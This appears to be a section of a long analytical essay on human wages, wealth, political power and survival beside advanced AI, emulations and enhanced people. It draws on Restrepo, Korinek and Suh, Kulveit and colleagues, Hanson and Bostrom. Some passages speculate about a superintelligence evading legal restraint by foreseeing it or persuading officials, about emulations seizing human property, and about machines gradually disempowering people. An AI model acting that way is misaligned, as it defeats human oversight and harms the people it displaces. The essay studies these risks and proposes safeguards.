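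One might expect people and machines to divide the bottleneck work between them, as two trading countries do. But suppose machines made ever more boilers while only people installed them. Boilers would pile up in warehouses until somebody put machines to installing them. Once machines do some of every kind of bottleneck work, a worker adds to output only what the computing power she saves would have added:

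wage = output from one unit of computing power × units needed to do her work.

In the basic model both terms level off, so her wage levels off too, while the economy keeps growing. If machines also do the science, each unit of computing power becomes more productive and her wage rises, but wages still shrink towards zero as a share of all income. Restrepo cites an estimate that computing power could eventually reach 10⁵⁴ operations a second. If eight billion people's brains each performed 10¹⁸ operations a second, the top of his range, their combined wages would then be less than one part in a hundred trillion trillion of world income.

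In his model, people keep doing a job when so many compete for it that their wages fall below the cost of the computing power that would replace them. Fortune (2026) reported the argument more reassuringly, as a reason to think that most jobs will survive because they aren't important enough to automate.

Restrepo finds that total wages would be no lower than before AGI. Any group of workers could set up a zone without AGI and produce what they used to, so employers elsewhere would have to pay them at least what they could earn there. He grants that this argument fails if the zone must compete with machines for scarce resources such as land. He argues that wages and land rents together would still rise, but that doesn't help the granddaughter if she is a tenant.

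Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, reach a gloomier result. They treat work as a collection of tasks that require different amounts of computation. Machines can do every task below a threshold, which rises over time. Output needs all the tasks, and more of one is a poor substitute for another. With the degree of substitution they choose for their simulations,

output = *A* / (Φ²/*K* + (1 − Φ)²/*L*),

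where Φ is the share of tasks that machines can do, *K* is the stock of machines and other capital, *L* is labour and *A* is productivity. The wage is the extra output from one more unit of labour. Automation raises the value of the tasks left to people, but it also crowds people into fewer of them. Starting from their values and keeping capital fixed gives these results:

| Share of tasks machines can do | Output (start = 100) | Wage (start = 100) |
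|---|---|---|
| 61% (start) | 100 | 100 |
| 70% | 119 | 83 |
| 75% | 127 | 65 |
| 80% | 131 | 44 |
| 82% or more | 131 | 36 |

Wages fall by almost two-thirds while nearly a fifth of tasks are still beyond any machine. Investment works in the other direction. If capital had grown tenfold by the time machines could do 82% of tasks, the wage would be about five times what it was at the start. Korinek and Suh therefore describe a race between automation and the accumulation of capital, and they simulate several versions:

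- If automation continues at roughly its historical pace, wages rise for ever.
- If machines can do everything within 20 years, output ends up growing by 18% a year, but wages collapse before the 20 years are over.
- If they can do everything within five years, the collapse comes after about three.
- If a burst of automation leaves many hard tasks undone, wages collapse and start to recover around the ninth year.

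Scarce land or minerals slow the building of machines, so wages eventually collapse even if some tasks are always done only by people.

Once machines can do every task, the wage in the basic model stays at 36% of its starting level, however much capital there is. That is what people would produce with no machines at all. The basic model and Restrepo's disagree less than they seem to, because Restrepo compares wages after AGI with those in an economy that has no computing power, rather than with the starting wage. The granddaughter earns a good wage today because vans, tools and power stations are useless without people like her. When they can run without her, she loses the part of her wage that came from being needed.

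Korinek and Suh's model has a single typical household that owns all the labour and capital, so the household still gets richer when wages collapse. Real people who own only their labour would not get richer, because they would have no income from capital to replace their lost wages.

Some people might still earn a living from work that customers want a human to do. Korinek and Suh call these jobs, such as those of priests and judges, "nostalgic jobs", and find that wages could keep growing if there were enough of them. Restrepo doubts that the human touch alone would protect a job. He asks whether parents would keep a sick child from a far better machine doctor because it lacked that touch. But he thinks people may still work in hospitality and live performance, since growth may not depend on these jobs and automating them could take a great deal of computing power. In his basic model, however,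 wages for such work would not keep rising.

### The price of supporting everyone

World output is about $14,000 a year per person. Suppose that machines make it grow by 10% a year, and that governments pay everyone today's $14,000 every year. After *n* years the payments would equal 1/1.1ⁿ of output, which is 39% after 10 years, 9% after 25 and less than 1% after 49. They would fall below 1% after 28 years if output grew by 18% a year, and after 156 years if it grew by 3%.

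The first decade or two would be the hardest, since 39% is more than the average rich country now collects in all its taxes, though many people would still have wages then and wouldn't need the full amount. The other difficulty is land. If rents rise as fast as output, a payment that rents a family house today will rent only a small fraction of that space in fifty years. People would need a guaranteed amount of land, or a payment that rises with rents.

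### Owning the machines

A payment can stop even if it costs the payer very little, so the brother and his granddaughter might prefer to own some of the machines. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel (2025) expect ownership to become extremely unequal. They argue that capital has needed workers until now. When there are more hammers than workers to use them, hammers lose value and labor gains it. Trammell and Patel therefore think the economist Thomas Piketty was wrong to claim that inequality has always tended to grow until a war or a spendthrift heir interrupts it. But if robots can use the hammers, a rich family can keep adding capital without running out of workers, and Piketty may be right about the future.

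Suppose two families have equal fortunes that earn 10% a year, and one spends half of its return while the other spends a tenth. After a century, the thriftier family is 42 times as rich as the other. In Trammell and Patel's introduction, Patel says he expects the descendants of today's most patient and sophisticated AI investors to end up "controlling all the galaxies".

*Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (Albrecht, 2026) separates two claims in the essay: that labour's share of income will go to zero, and that a global progressive tax on capital is "essentially the only way" to stop inequality becoming extreme if it does. Someone could accept the first claim and still think that the granddaughter needs much less than such a tax. A government would have to take nearly 4% of the thrifty family's fortune every year to keep the two families level, but it would eventually need less than 1% of output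 to cover everyone's living costs. However, people with a billionth of the world's wealth might live well and still lose every contest over land or legislation.

Other critics dispute the assumption that property law will survive. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, complains that economic debates of this kind often depend on unstated and even absurd assumptions. According to Slashdot's *Stratechery Pushes Back on AI Capital Dystopia Predictions*, the analyst Ben Thompson finds it contradictory to assume that AI does everything while property law stays the same. He also points out that people found new work when farms stopped needing them, but that precedent is weak here because they moved to jobs that machines couldn't do.

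Even under stable law, owning older kinds of wealth may not be enough to protect people's position. English landowners were in a very strong position when the industrial revolution began, but they still lost power to entrepreneurs. Many people also have almost nothing to invest, since the poorer half of the world's population owns about 2% of the world's wealth. Social Europe's *How to Control the Increase of Income Inequality Due to New Technologies?* (2025) recommends spreading ownership more widely. Restrepo suggests treating computing power as a public resource, like land, and sharing out the returns.

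Alaska has tried something similar with oil. Since 1982, a public fund has paid every resident a yearly dividend. In 2016 the governor cut it by about half to help balance the budget, and the state's supreme court later ruled that he could. Public ownership made the dividend popular, but politicians could still reduce it. The dividend also went only to Alaskans. In an interview with Forethought, Trammell discusses why poor countries might stop catching up with rich ones after full automation. A country with no data centres would have little to tax and could no longer attract factories with cheap labour, so its people would need payments from foreign governments they can't vote for.

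### Whether human law would still rule

The value of a share certificate or a pension depends on courts and police enforcing the owner's claim. Simon Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, asks whether the human legal order would remain sovereign over minds that can plan faster and further ahead than the people who wrote its laws. Licences, liability and penalties work only if the state can enforce them. A superintelligence might foresee every attempt to restrain it, or persuade officials not to try.

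Intelligence alone doesn't put anyone above the law, because many ordinary people can cooperate to send even a brilliant fraudster to prison. But that requires humans to control most of the force. If machines police other machines, human law lasts only as long as the police machines are willing to enforce it. They might be willing if they rely on the same law to protect contracts among themselves, as the economist Robin Hanson has argued. History gives limited support for this hope, since European settlers kept contracts with one another while taking land from the people who already lived there.

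Chesterman suggests that states could reserve legal personality, the capacity to hold rights and duties, for humans and their institutions. They could also make it a crime to build self-aware or self-replicating machines, let machines act for people but never in their own name, or agree on an international charter that changes as machines do. He thinks no state should make an AI a legal person at present. Denying AIs legal personality would help the granddaughter, because a machine that can't own anything can't outbid her for a flat in its own name. But a company can still buy flats, and its directors could sign whatever a machine recommends. To protect her, the law would also have to limit what directors may delegate to machines.

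### How people could lose power without an attack

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control of their societies even if no machine ever tried to take it:

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because none of these systems can run without human work and thought.
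2. Machines replace that work, because firms and states that use them outcompete those that don't.
3. People lose the influence that came from being needed, and then much of the influence they exercised on purpose.
4. Each loss makes the next one easier. A company that no longer needs workers can spend its profits on lobbying against the taxes that support them.
5. In the end people can't command enough resources to steer events, or perhaps even to feed themselves.

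In the United States, wages make up about 60% of national income, and consumer spending is about 70% of the economy. Firms roast coffee because people with wages buy it. If most income went to machines' owners, and machines decided how to spend it, firms would build more data centres and fewer cafés. In the milder outcome, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people stay rich but control a shrinking part of a growing economy. In the worse one, absolute disempowerment, machines bid up the price of land and energy until people can't afford necessities.

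Governments have needed people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, which gave rulers a reason to build schools and extend the vote. A government funded by taxes from data centres would lose little if workers went on strike. Human soldiers can also refuse orders, which robot soldiers would do only if someone had built them to. During the attempted coup in Moscow in 1991, special forces declined to storm the parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days.

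Culture has had a similar limit, because a belief that ruins the people who hold it tends to die out with them. Machines could keep spreading such a belief after it had harmed its human followers. Kulveit and colleagues see a small early example in "Sydney", an emotionally volatile personality that appeared in Microsoft's chatbot in 2023. News stories and posts about Sydney entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting could make models from other companies adopt the personality. It did little harm, but it shows how machines can pass on behaviour that nobody chose.

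This argument counts against the universal payment. The payment replaces people's economic power with a claim on the state just when the state needs them least, and it gives officials power over everyone who depends on the money.

### Oil states and pensioners

Countries that live on oil are the nearest existing test of what happens when a state does not depend on its people's work, and Kulveit and colleagues cite them. Equatorial Guinea became oil-rich in the 1990s, but most of its people stayed poor, and the same man has been president since 1979. Kuwait gives its citizens secure jobs and generous subsidies. In 2024 its emir dissolved the elected parliament and suspended parts of the constitution, and the benefits continued. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil in 1969 and remains one. It saves the oil money in a public fund.

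Studies that compare many countries disagree. Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil tends to make governments less democratic, while Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods and reported in 2011 that it generally doesn't. The evidence therefore doesn't show that rulers who don't need taxpayers always neglect them. Norway's example suggests that institutions can survive oil wealth if they are strong before the money arrives. But every oil state has still needed human soldiers and officials, who can desert their ruler. Many of Muammar Gaddafi's did when Libyans rose against him in 2011, and his oil income couldn't save him. A ruler whose army and administration were automated would not face such desertions.

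States already support people who have no economic leverage, which is a reason for optimism. Rich countries spend about 8% of national income on public pensions, although pensioners could not hurt the economy by striking. Pensioners do vote in large numbers, and younger workers expect to grow old themselves and would have to support their own parents if the state didn't. Children can neither vote nor strike, and most states protect them because adults love them.

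These groups are safe because other humans have power and care about them, or expect to join them. The sister no longer expects to grow old, though she still loves her brother. If people like her own the machines, his pension may be secure for a long time. If machines make the decisions, his pension depends on their goals. Even human sympathy has not always protected people. From 1939, Nazi Germany murdered disabled people whom it described as a burden. In August 1941, after public protests, Hitler officially halted the gassing programme, but the killing continued in secret. The protests had some effect because he still cared what the public thought.

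### Machines that speak for people

Alignment might solve much of this. If the granddaughter owned an aligned AI as capable as a company's lawyers, it could read every bill before parliament and warn her which ones would weaken her position. It could also negotiate with the AIs of millions of other people at almost no cost. Companies often win political fights because each citizen has too little at stake to organise, and AI delegates would remove that advantage.

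Kulveit and colleagues include AI delegates among their own proposals, but they don't think that aligning each AI with its user's intentions is enough. A company that wants lower taxes would have an aligned AI too. A tenant with the best lawyer in the country may still have to leave when the lease ends, because a lawyer can use bargaining power well but can't always create it. The tenant's AI delegate would also need computing power, and the landlord's delegate may have a thousand times as much.

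The case for optimism is much stronger if the most powerful AIs serve everyone, not just whoever pays for them. Such AIs could notice if people were gradually losing power and correct it, and they wouldn't need people's taxes as a reason to do so. This gradual disempowerment is mainly a danger if each AI is aligned only with its owner. Whether the most powerful AIs serve the public is a political decision, and people have the most influence over it while governments still need them.

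*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises a different assumption, that AI keeps advancing without interruption while people gradually lose power. People who have lost their jobs can interrupt it by voting for a ban, and towns can do so by refusing data centres. But a ban in one country gives other countries an advantage, and this competition drives the second step of the argument.

### Proposals for keeping influence

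Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan. They would start by measuring the problem, for example by tracking machines' share of output and how many major corporate decisions machines make. They would also tax AI revenue, require human oversight of critical decisions and restrict what AIs may own. They expect such limits to be stopgaps, because companies will try harder to evade a rule the more profit it costs them. For the longer term, they want research on how to keep a society of people and machines serving human interests.

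In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine propose building AI that makes ordinary people more productive, giving it to as many people as possible, and strengthening democratic institutions. These measures could help people keep their bargaining power for longer, but they can't keep people economically necessary once machines do every task better without human help.

Chesterman mentions a statement from late 2025, with some 68,000 signatures, that calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it.

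Governments could also reserve some jobs for humans. Korinek and Suh consider this as a way to support wages, but it may matter more for political power. A law could require human soldiers to authorise the use of force, human judges to decide cases and human officials to release public money. These jobs would employ only a small part of the population, but a ruler who wanted to stop the brother's pension would again need many people to cooperate. These people would have to do more than sign a machine's recommendation, which would slow decisions. A country at risk of attack would hesitate to slow its military decisions unless its rivals did the same, so the requirement for soldiers would need a treaty with inspections.

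## Whether unmodified humans would last beside enhanced and digital ones

Suppose governments write these protections into law in time, so that the brother's granddaughter keeps her income and her vote, and no human or machine tries to kill her. Unmodified humans could still disappear over the following centuries, because their children choose to become enhanced or digital, or because enhanced and digital people multiply faster.

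A group's share of the population can fall while its numbers rise. Suppose there are 4 billion unmodified people, whose numbers grow by 0.1% a year, and 4 billion enhanced or digital people, whose numbers grow by 1.1%. After 500 years there are

4 × 1.001⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 6.6 billion unmodified people and 4 × 1.011⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 950 billion others.

The unmodified have fallen from half the population to 0.7% of it, although their number has grown by 65%. A falling share is dangerous because the other groups could outvote them whenever the groups disagree, and could outbid them for land. But a falling share alone doesn't end a group. The Amish, a Christian community that avoids cars and much other modern technology, are about one in 800 Americans, and their numbers are growing fast.

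### Minds that only multiply

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom described how unrestrained competition could fill the world with minds that lack most of what people value:

1. Digital minds could copy themselves in minutes and differ from one another far more than humans do.
2. Some would spend part of their resources on things they enjoy, such as music, jokes and friendship. Others would spend everything on making more of themselves.
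3. The second kind would grow faster, and even a 1% difference is enough to take over in a few centuries.
4. Without restraint, almost all minds would eventually be of the second kind, even if nobody had used violence.

In the milder version, the winners work all the time and never play, and in the worse one they aren't conscious. An emulation might rent a module that does arithmetic better than her own simulated neurons, then others for language and planning. Competition could push her to replace one part after another until the system was no longer conscious.

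Bostrom argued that play might not survive, even though evolution produced it, because much of it may have spread as a way to display qualities such as health. A man who dances all night shows that he is healthy, and that is hard to fake. A digital mind could prove its abilities by letting others inspect its code, so it would gain nothing by dancing.

The argument assumes that copies inherit their makers' motives, that enjoyment uses up resources that could have gone into growth, and that nobody limits copying. Bostrom offered it as a possibility, not a forecast. In 2012 Carl Shulman questioned whether enjoyment would slow anyone down much. People who want a happy galaxy can settle it as fast as anybody else and enjoy it afterwards, so competition may favour those who delay enjoyment over those who feel none. This is a good reply if the settlers end up with secure borders, but if rivals can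 still take stars from owners who begin to relax, the owners would have to keep putting off enjoyment indefinitely.

The argument implies that the brother is in danger even though he isn't trying to multiply. A lineage that leaves his valley alone grows slightly more slowly than one that covers it with solar panels. Eventually, lineages of the second kind would own everything around the valley, and they would have no motive to protect it.

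### Living off the emulations

Hanson gave a more detailed picture in *The Age of Em* (2016). He supposes that emulations, which he calls ems, are the first cheap machines with human-level abilities. According to Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, he expects companies to scan only a few hundred to a thousand people, mostly from among the world's most productive, and to make billions or trillions of copies of each. In his scenario, the economy would double every month, compared with about every 15 years now.

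In MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), Hanson explains that the emulations typically think 1,000 times as fast as people and earn barely enough to pay for their own existence. All humans soon have to retire, but because they owned everything at the start, they are rich as a group and quickly become richer. The emulations crowd into a few dense cities and leave the rest of the Earth to humans, "at least for a while".

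If investments grew as fast as the economy Hanson describes, $1,000 would become about $4 million in a year and $17 billion in two. Someone with no savings would still have nothing. Hanson thinks the whole change could take as little as five years, so he wants everyone to have assets or insurance before it starts.

The economist Bryan Caplan made two objections to the book in a post on Econlib (2016). He argued that if humans own nearly everything, the emulations dominate them no more than workers dominate shareholders. He also expected employers to copy docile people who would never rebel. Hanson replied in the comments that emulations aren't always so easy to control, and that shareholders have little control over public companies.

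Caplan's other objection is that if emulations are as human as Hanson claims, humans won't keep their property for long. He supposed that each generation of emulations has a 0.5% chance of seizing it, and put the risk at around 40% per human year. That requires about 100 generations of emulations a year. At 1,000 times human speed and 25 years to a generation there would be 40, so the yearly risk would be

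1 − 0.995⁴⁰ ≈ 18%.

Even then, humans would have only a 13% chance of keeping their property for ten years. A 99% chance of keeping it for a century would require a risk below one in 400,000 in each generation.

Hanson had argued that emulations would hesitate to rob humans because both would depend on the same courts and banks, and because emulations would have human friends and retired emulations to protect. When Caplan pressed him in a second exchange on Econlib (2016), Hanson said he had offered only "a reasonable hope" and could say little about what would follow the age of emulations, which might last a year or two. Caplan assumes that each generation faces the same, independent risk, but laws that emulations themselves rely on might become more secure with age. Still, Hanson gives no reason to think the risk would be anywhere near one in 400,000.

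Caplan also thought monthly doubling absurd, because shortages, zoning laws and hundreds of other obstacles would get in the way. Hanson answered that farming and industry had each brought a huge jump in growth despite obstacles. A commenter, Bill Woolsey, asked what the emulations would produce and why. Hanson replied that a subsistence economy mostly produces what its members need to subsist, which for emulations means computers, energy and cooling. This didn't explain why human owners would let their resources go into making ever more emulations, and Woolsey asked about that a few days later.

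Hanson's order of events now looks unlikely. AI models help to prove famous theorems, while by the end of 2024 the largest adult brain anyone had completely mapped was a fruit fly's. Humans might still live off investments in an economy run by AIs, but they would lose one of his safeguards, because they would have no family ties to the AIs.

### Merging to keep up

Some people conclude that humans should join the competitors. Altman, in *The Merge*, a blog post from 2017, argued in roughly these steps:

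1. Unless people destroy themselves first, they will create superhuman AI, genetic enhancement and brain-computer interfaces. This "probably cannot be stopped".
2. If two species both want to be dominant and only one can be, they will come into conflict.
3. A merge could put everyone on one team whose members care about each other.
4. A merge is therefore probably the best case, and without one humans may fade into a side branch of evolution.

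Altman used "merge" to mean anything from electrodes in the brain to a very close friendship with a chatbot. The granddaughter could merge through such a friendship and remain unmodified, but she would not think any faster.

He supported the first step with a rule that scientific advances eventually happen if physics allows them. Even if that is true, people can limit how they use discoveries. Several countries know how to test nuclear weapons in the open air, and none has done so since 1980. The post also ends with a call for worldwide coordination, which would be of little use if nothing could be restrained. Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* gives a better reason for pessimism by arguing that strict limits on AI would require unprecedented surveillance and coercion. That is a serious objection to restraint, but a merge that people accept only because they can't otherwise survive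 also involves coercion.

The second step doesn't apply to the brother, who doesn't want to be dominant. The third step depends on members of the same species looking after each other, which humans often don't do.

The human part of a person who merges with a machine probably wouldn't survive either. A person with an implant can keep pace with a machine only if her brain does almost none of the thinking. Merged people would then compete with one another. The less their brains did, the faster they would be, and the fastest would have no biological brain at all. Merging therefore won't save the human part for long unless someone can restrain competition, and in that case unmodified people wouldn't need to merge. The best remaining argument is for merging as a temporary measure, because enhanced people might be better able to set up those restraints while there is still time.

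In May 2026, Altman said that OpenAI wants to build tools to augment people. This doesn't strictly contradict his 2017 post, because he was stating one company's aim, while the post predicted what the whole world would do. Another company can still build the replacements. The difference matters to the granddaughter because she can put a tool down. But if landlords and courts deal only with people who use one, she will have no practical way to refuse it.

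Torres, in The Nation, thinks the owners of the technology would never let the masses merge with it. That may be too confident a reading of their motives, but it suggests that people could be left behind because they were denied the chance to merge, not only because they refused it, as the brother does.

### Leaving by choice

The same article quotes Kurzweil's warning that anyone who chooses not to upgrade "won't be around for very long to influence the debate". Many people might upgrade for that reason alone.

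Suppose two equally able candidates compete for a city council seat, and winning is worth 10 points to each. An upgrade would make its owner the better debater, but its price, risk and trouble together subtract 2 points. If both or neither upgrade, each has an even chance of winning.

| | First candidate gets | Second candidate gets |
|---|---|---|
| Neither upgrades | 5 | 5 |
| Only the first upgrades | 8 | 0 |
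| Both upgrade | 3 | 3 |

Each does better by upgrading, whatever the other does, so both upgrade and end up with 3 instead of 5. If a better upgrade comes out next year at the same price, both will buy it and end up with 1. They could agree to stop, as athletes agree to drug tests, but only if somebody can detect the upgrades.

This reasoning applies only to prizes that depend on being better than someone else. If the upgrade also prevented dementia, both candidates might benefit from that. Superintelligence would also remove jobs as a major prize, because even an enhanced woman would be far too slow to compete with machines for them. The granddaughter would feel the pressure elsewhere, in elections, in romance, and perhaps most of all among her friends, if they began to talk faster than she could follow.

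A community can die out this way although nobody drives it out. Leaving aside the few who die young, a couple needs two children to replace itself. If a fraction *q* of each generation leaves, the number of children each woman needs is

2 / (1 − *q*).

If 10% of each generation leaves, a community needs about 2.2 children per woman to maintain its size. The American average is 1.5, according to Penn State. At that rate, with the same share leaving, each generation would be 67.5% as large as the one before. A community of a million would shrink to about 20,000 in ten generations and to fewer than 400 in twenty.

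The age at which people leave makes a great difference. The sister took her first treatment at 70, when she was past having children by ordinary means. If most people left at her age, the next generation would be just as large, as long as their children didn't leave early. Being unmodified might then become a stage of life. People would grow up, raise families and accept treatment when they began to feel old, and the brother would have hardly any neighbours aged 85.

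### Holdouts and the Amish

In *Cyborgs v 'holdout humans'*, the futurist Anders Sandberg predicts that humanity will split into several species. He expects some people to refuse enhancement even if it becomes as cheap as a mobile phone, and these holdouts to form one species that calls itself the "real humans". In the year one million, he imagines, people much like us still live on an Earth that is mostly wilderness, though there are fewer of them than now. Most minds are software running in orbit round the Sun. He compares the holdouts to the Amish, whose way of life the surrounding United States makes possible and protects.

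The Amish population is growing. In June 2026 there were about 421,200 Amish in North America, 32% more than in 2017, according to Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026*. The profile gives a doubling time of about 20 years, but its own figures imply about 22 years at the average rate since 2017, and 28 at last year's rate. The number of congregations rose from 200 in 1951 to 3,115 in 2025, according to the college's *Population Growth*.

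Nearly all of this growth comes from births. Amish women have 6.1 children on average, and about 85% of people born Amish stay. Amish America's *Study* reports that researchers found only 154 converts in roughly a century, many of whom later left. Of the 154, 24 belonged to a few churches in Maine that hold services in English, so a more welcoming community might attract more converts.

The stricter groups keep more of their children. *The Retention of Young People by the Quakers and the Amish* gives figures for three groups in Ohio in 2005, and the last column is calculated from those figures using the formula above.

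| Group, strictest first | Children who stay | Children each woman needs to keep numbers level |
|---|---|---|
| Andy Weaver | 97% | 2.1 |
| Old Order | 86% | 2.3 |
| New Order | 60% | 3.3 |

All three would grow if women averaged six children, but large families might not last. Stone, Anderson and Thiehoff (2025), in *Amish fertility in the United States*, found modest signs of birth control among Amish women in general but none in the sample that probably represents the strictest groups.

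The Amish comparison is encouraging evidence that a small, unusual community can keep its members beside a rich and tempting society. It is much weaker evidence that people would keep refusing rejuvenation, because the Amish use modern medicine. Their life expectancy is 81.2 years, slightly above the American average. A young man who stays Amish gives up a car and a smartphone, whereas one who stayed unmodified might give up more than a thousand years of life. He would also face the choice again every time he fell ill, while an Amish person usually decides once whether to stay, in the late teens or early twenties.

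The Amish population also cannot keep growing forever. At its average growth rate since 2017, it would exceed two trillion in 500 years. Holdouts with a fixed amount of land would eventually need to have smaller families or send most of their children away.

### What lasting would require

Unmodified humans would need territory that others can't buy or seize. Indian law forbids outsiders to approach North Sentinel Island, and the small group who live there still hunt and fish beside a country of 1.4 billion people. But India has little use for the island. In 1868 the United States promised the Black Hills to the Sioux by treaty. An army expedition found gold there in 1874, and Congress took the land three years later. Sandberg thinks that, apart from the dangers humans already face, the most likely reason for biological humans to die out beside posthumans is a lack of respect, tolerance and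 binding contracts. The Sioux had a treaty, but it failed because the United States was both the stronger party and the one that enforced it.

Unmodified humans would therefore need someone strong enough to restrain their enhanced and digital neighbours. In response to his own argument about competition, Bostrom proposes a singleton, a single top-level authority that might be a world government, an alliance or a machine. It could limit copying, or tax minds that only multiply and subsidise those that also play. It would have to act before any lineage left for another star, because a pursuer might never catch up.

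Such a power would itself be dangerous, because the brother would have nobody to appeal to if it turned against him. Dividing it among several guardians would give him some protection, but they might then compete with each other. A workable compromise might let each guardian run its own affairs but require all of them to agree before anyone could change the rules on copying or enter the holdouts' land. A single hostile guardian could not then repeal the protections, though it might still try to break them by force.

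People would also need a right to stay unmodified without penalty. It would have to mean that nobody loses the vote, a home, ordinary medical care or a hearing in court for refusing an upgrade. It couldn't guarantee that unmodified people win as many elections or chess games as enhanced people do. The law would need to set deadlines in human time. If a court of emulations that thought 1,000 times as fast as people gave thirty days' notice by its own clocks, the granddaughter would have 43 minutes to reply. And if only enhanced people could understand the budget, she would need an adviser who worked for her alone.

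Rules for children are the hardest to write. A girl can decide about rejuvenation when she is old enough, but her parents have to decide whether to edit her embryo. If they refuse, she can never have the edit in that form, and if they accept, she will never have been unmodified. Habermas's worry about designed children gives parents a reason to refuse, but they would still be making the choice for her.

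Courts have already faced a milder version of the problem. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the US Supreme Court allowed Amish parents to take their children out of school after the eighth grade, at about 14. Justice William O. Douglas objected that the court should ask the children what they wanted, since one of them might want to be a pianist or an astronaut.

A fair rule for holdouts might require that every child learn about life outside, spend some time there before deciding, and have enough money to leave. Such a rule would probably lead more of them to leave. The Washington Examiner's *New research shows diversity among US Amish groups* puts losses among the more traditional Amish at under 6%, while MAP Ministry's piece of the same title reports that about half the children of the most progressive Amish leave. The researcher Donald Kraybill attributes part of the difference to seclusion,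 which can make the outside world seem distant and intimidating. Many high-fertility groups also shun relatives who leave, as Stone and colleagues note, and the law cannot force families to stay in contact.

If an honest rule led half of each generation to leave, each woman would need to have four children to keep the population level. A community averaging six children per woman could sustain that loss, and if its land were fixed, two-thirds of its children would need to leave anyway. A community averaging 2.2 would shrink by almost half every generation, and its elders would be tempted to keep young people ignorant so that they stayed. Communities with the largest families would therefore be best able to offer their children a real choice, but the women who stayed would have to bear and raise all those children.
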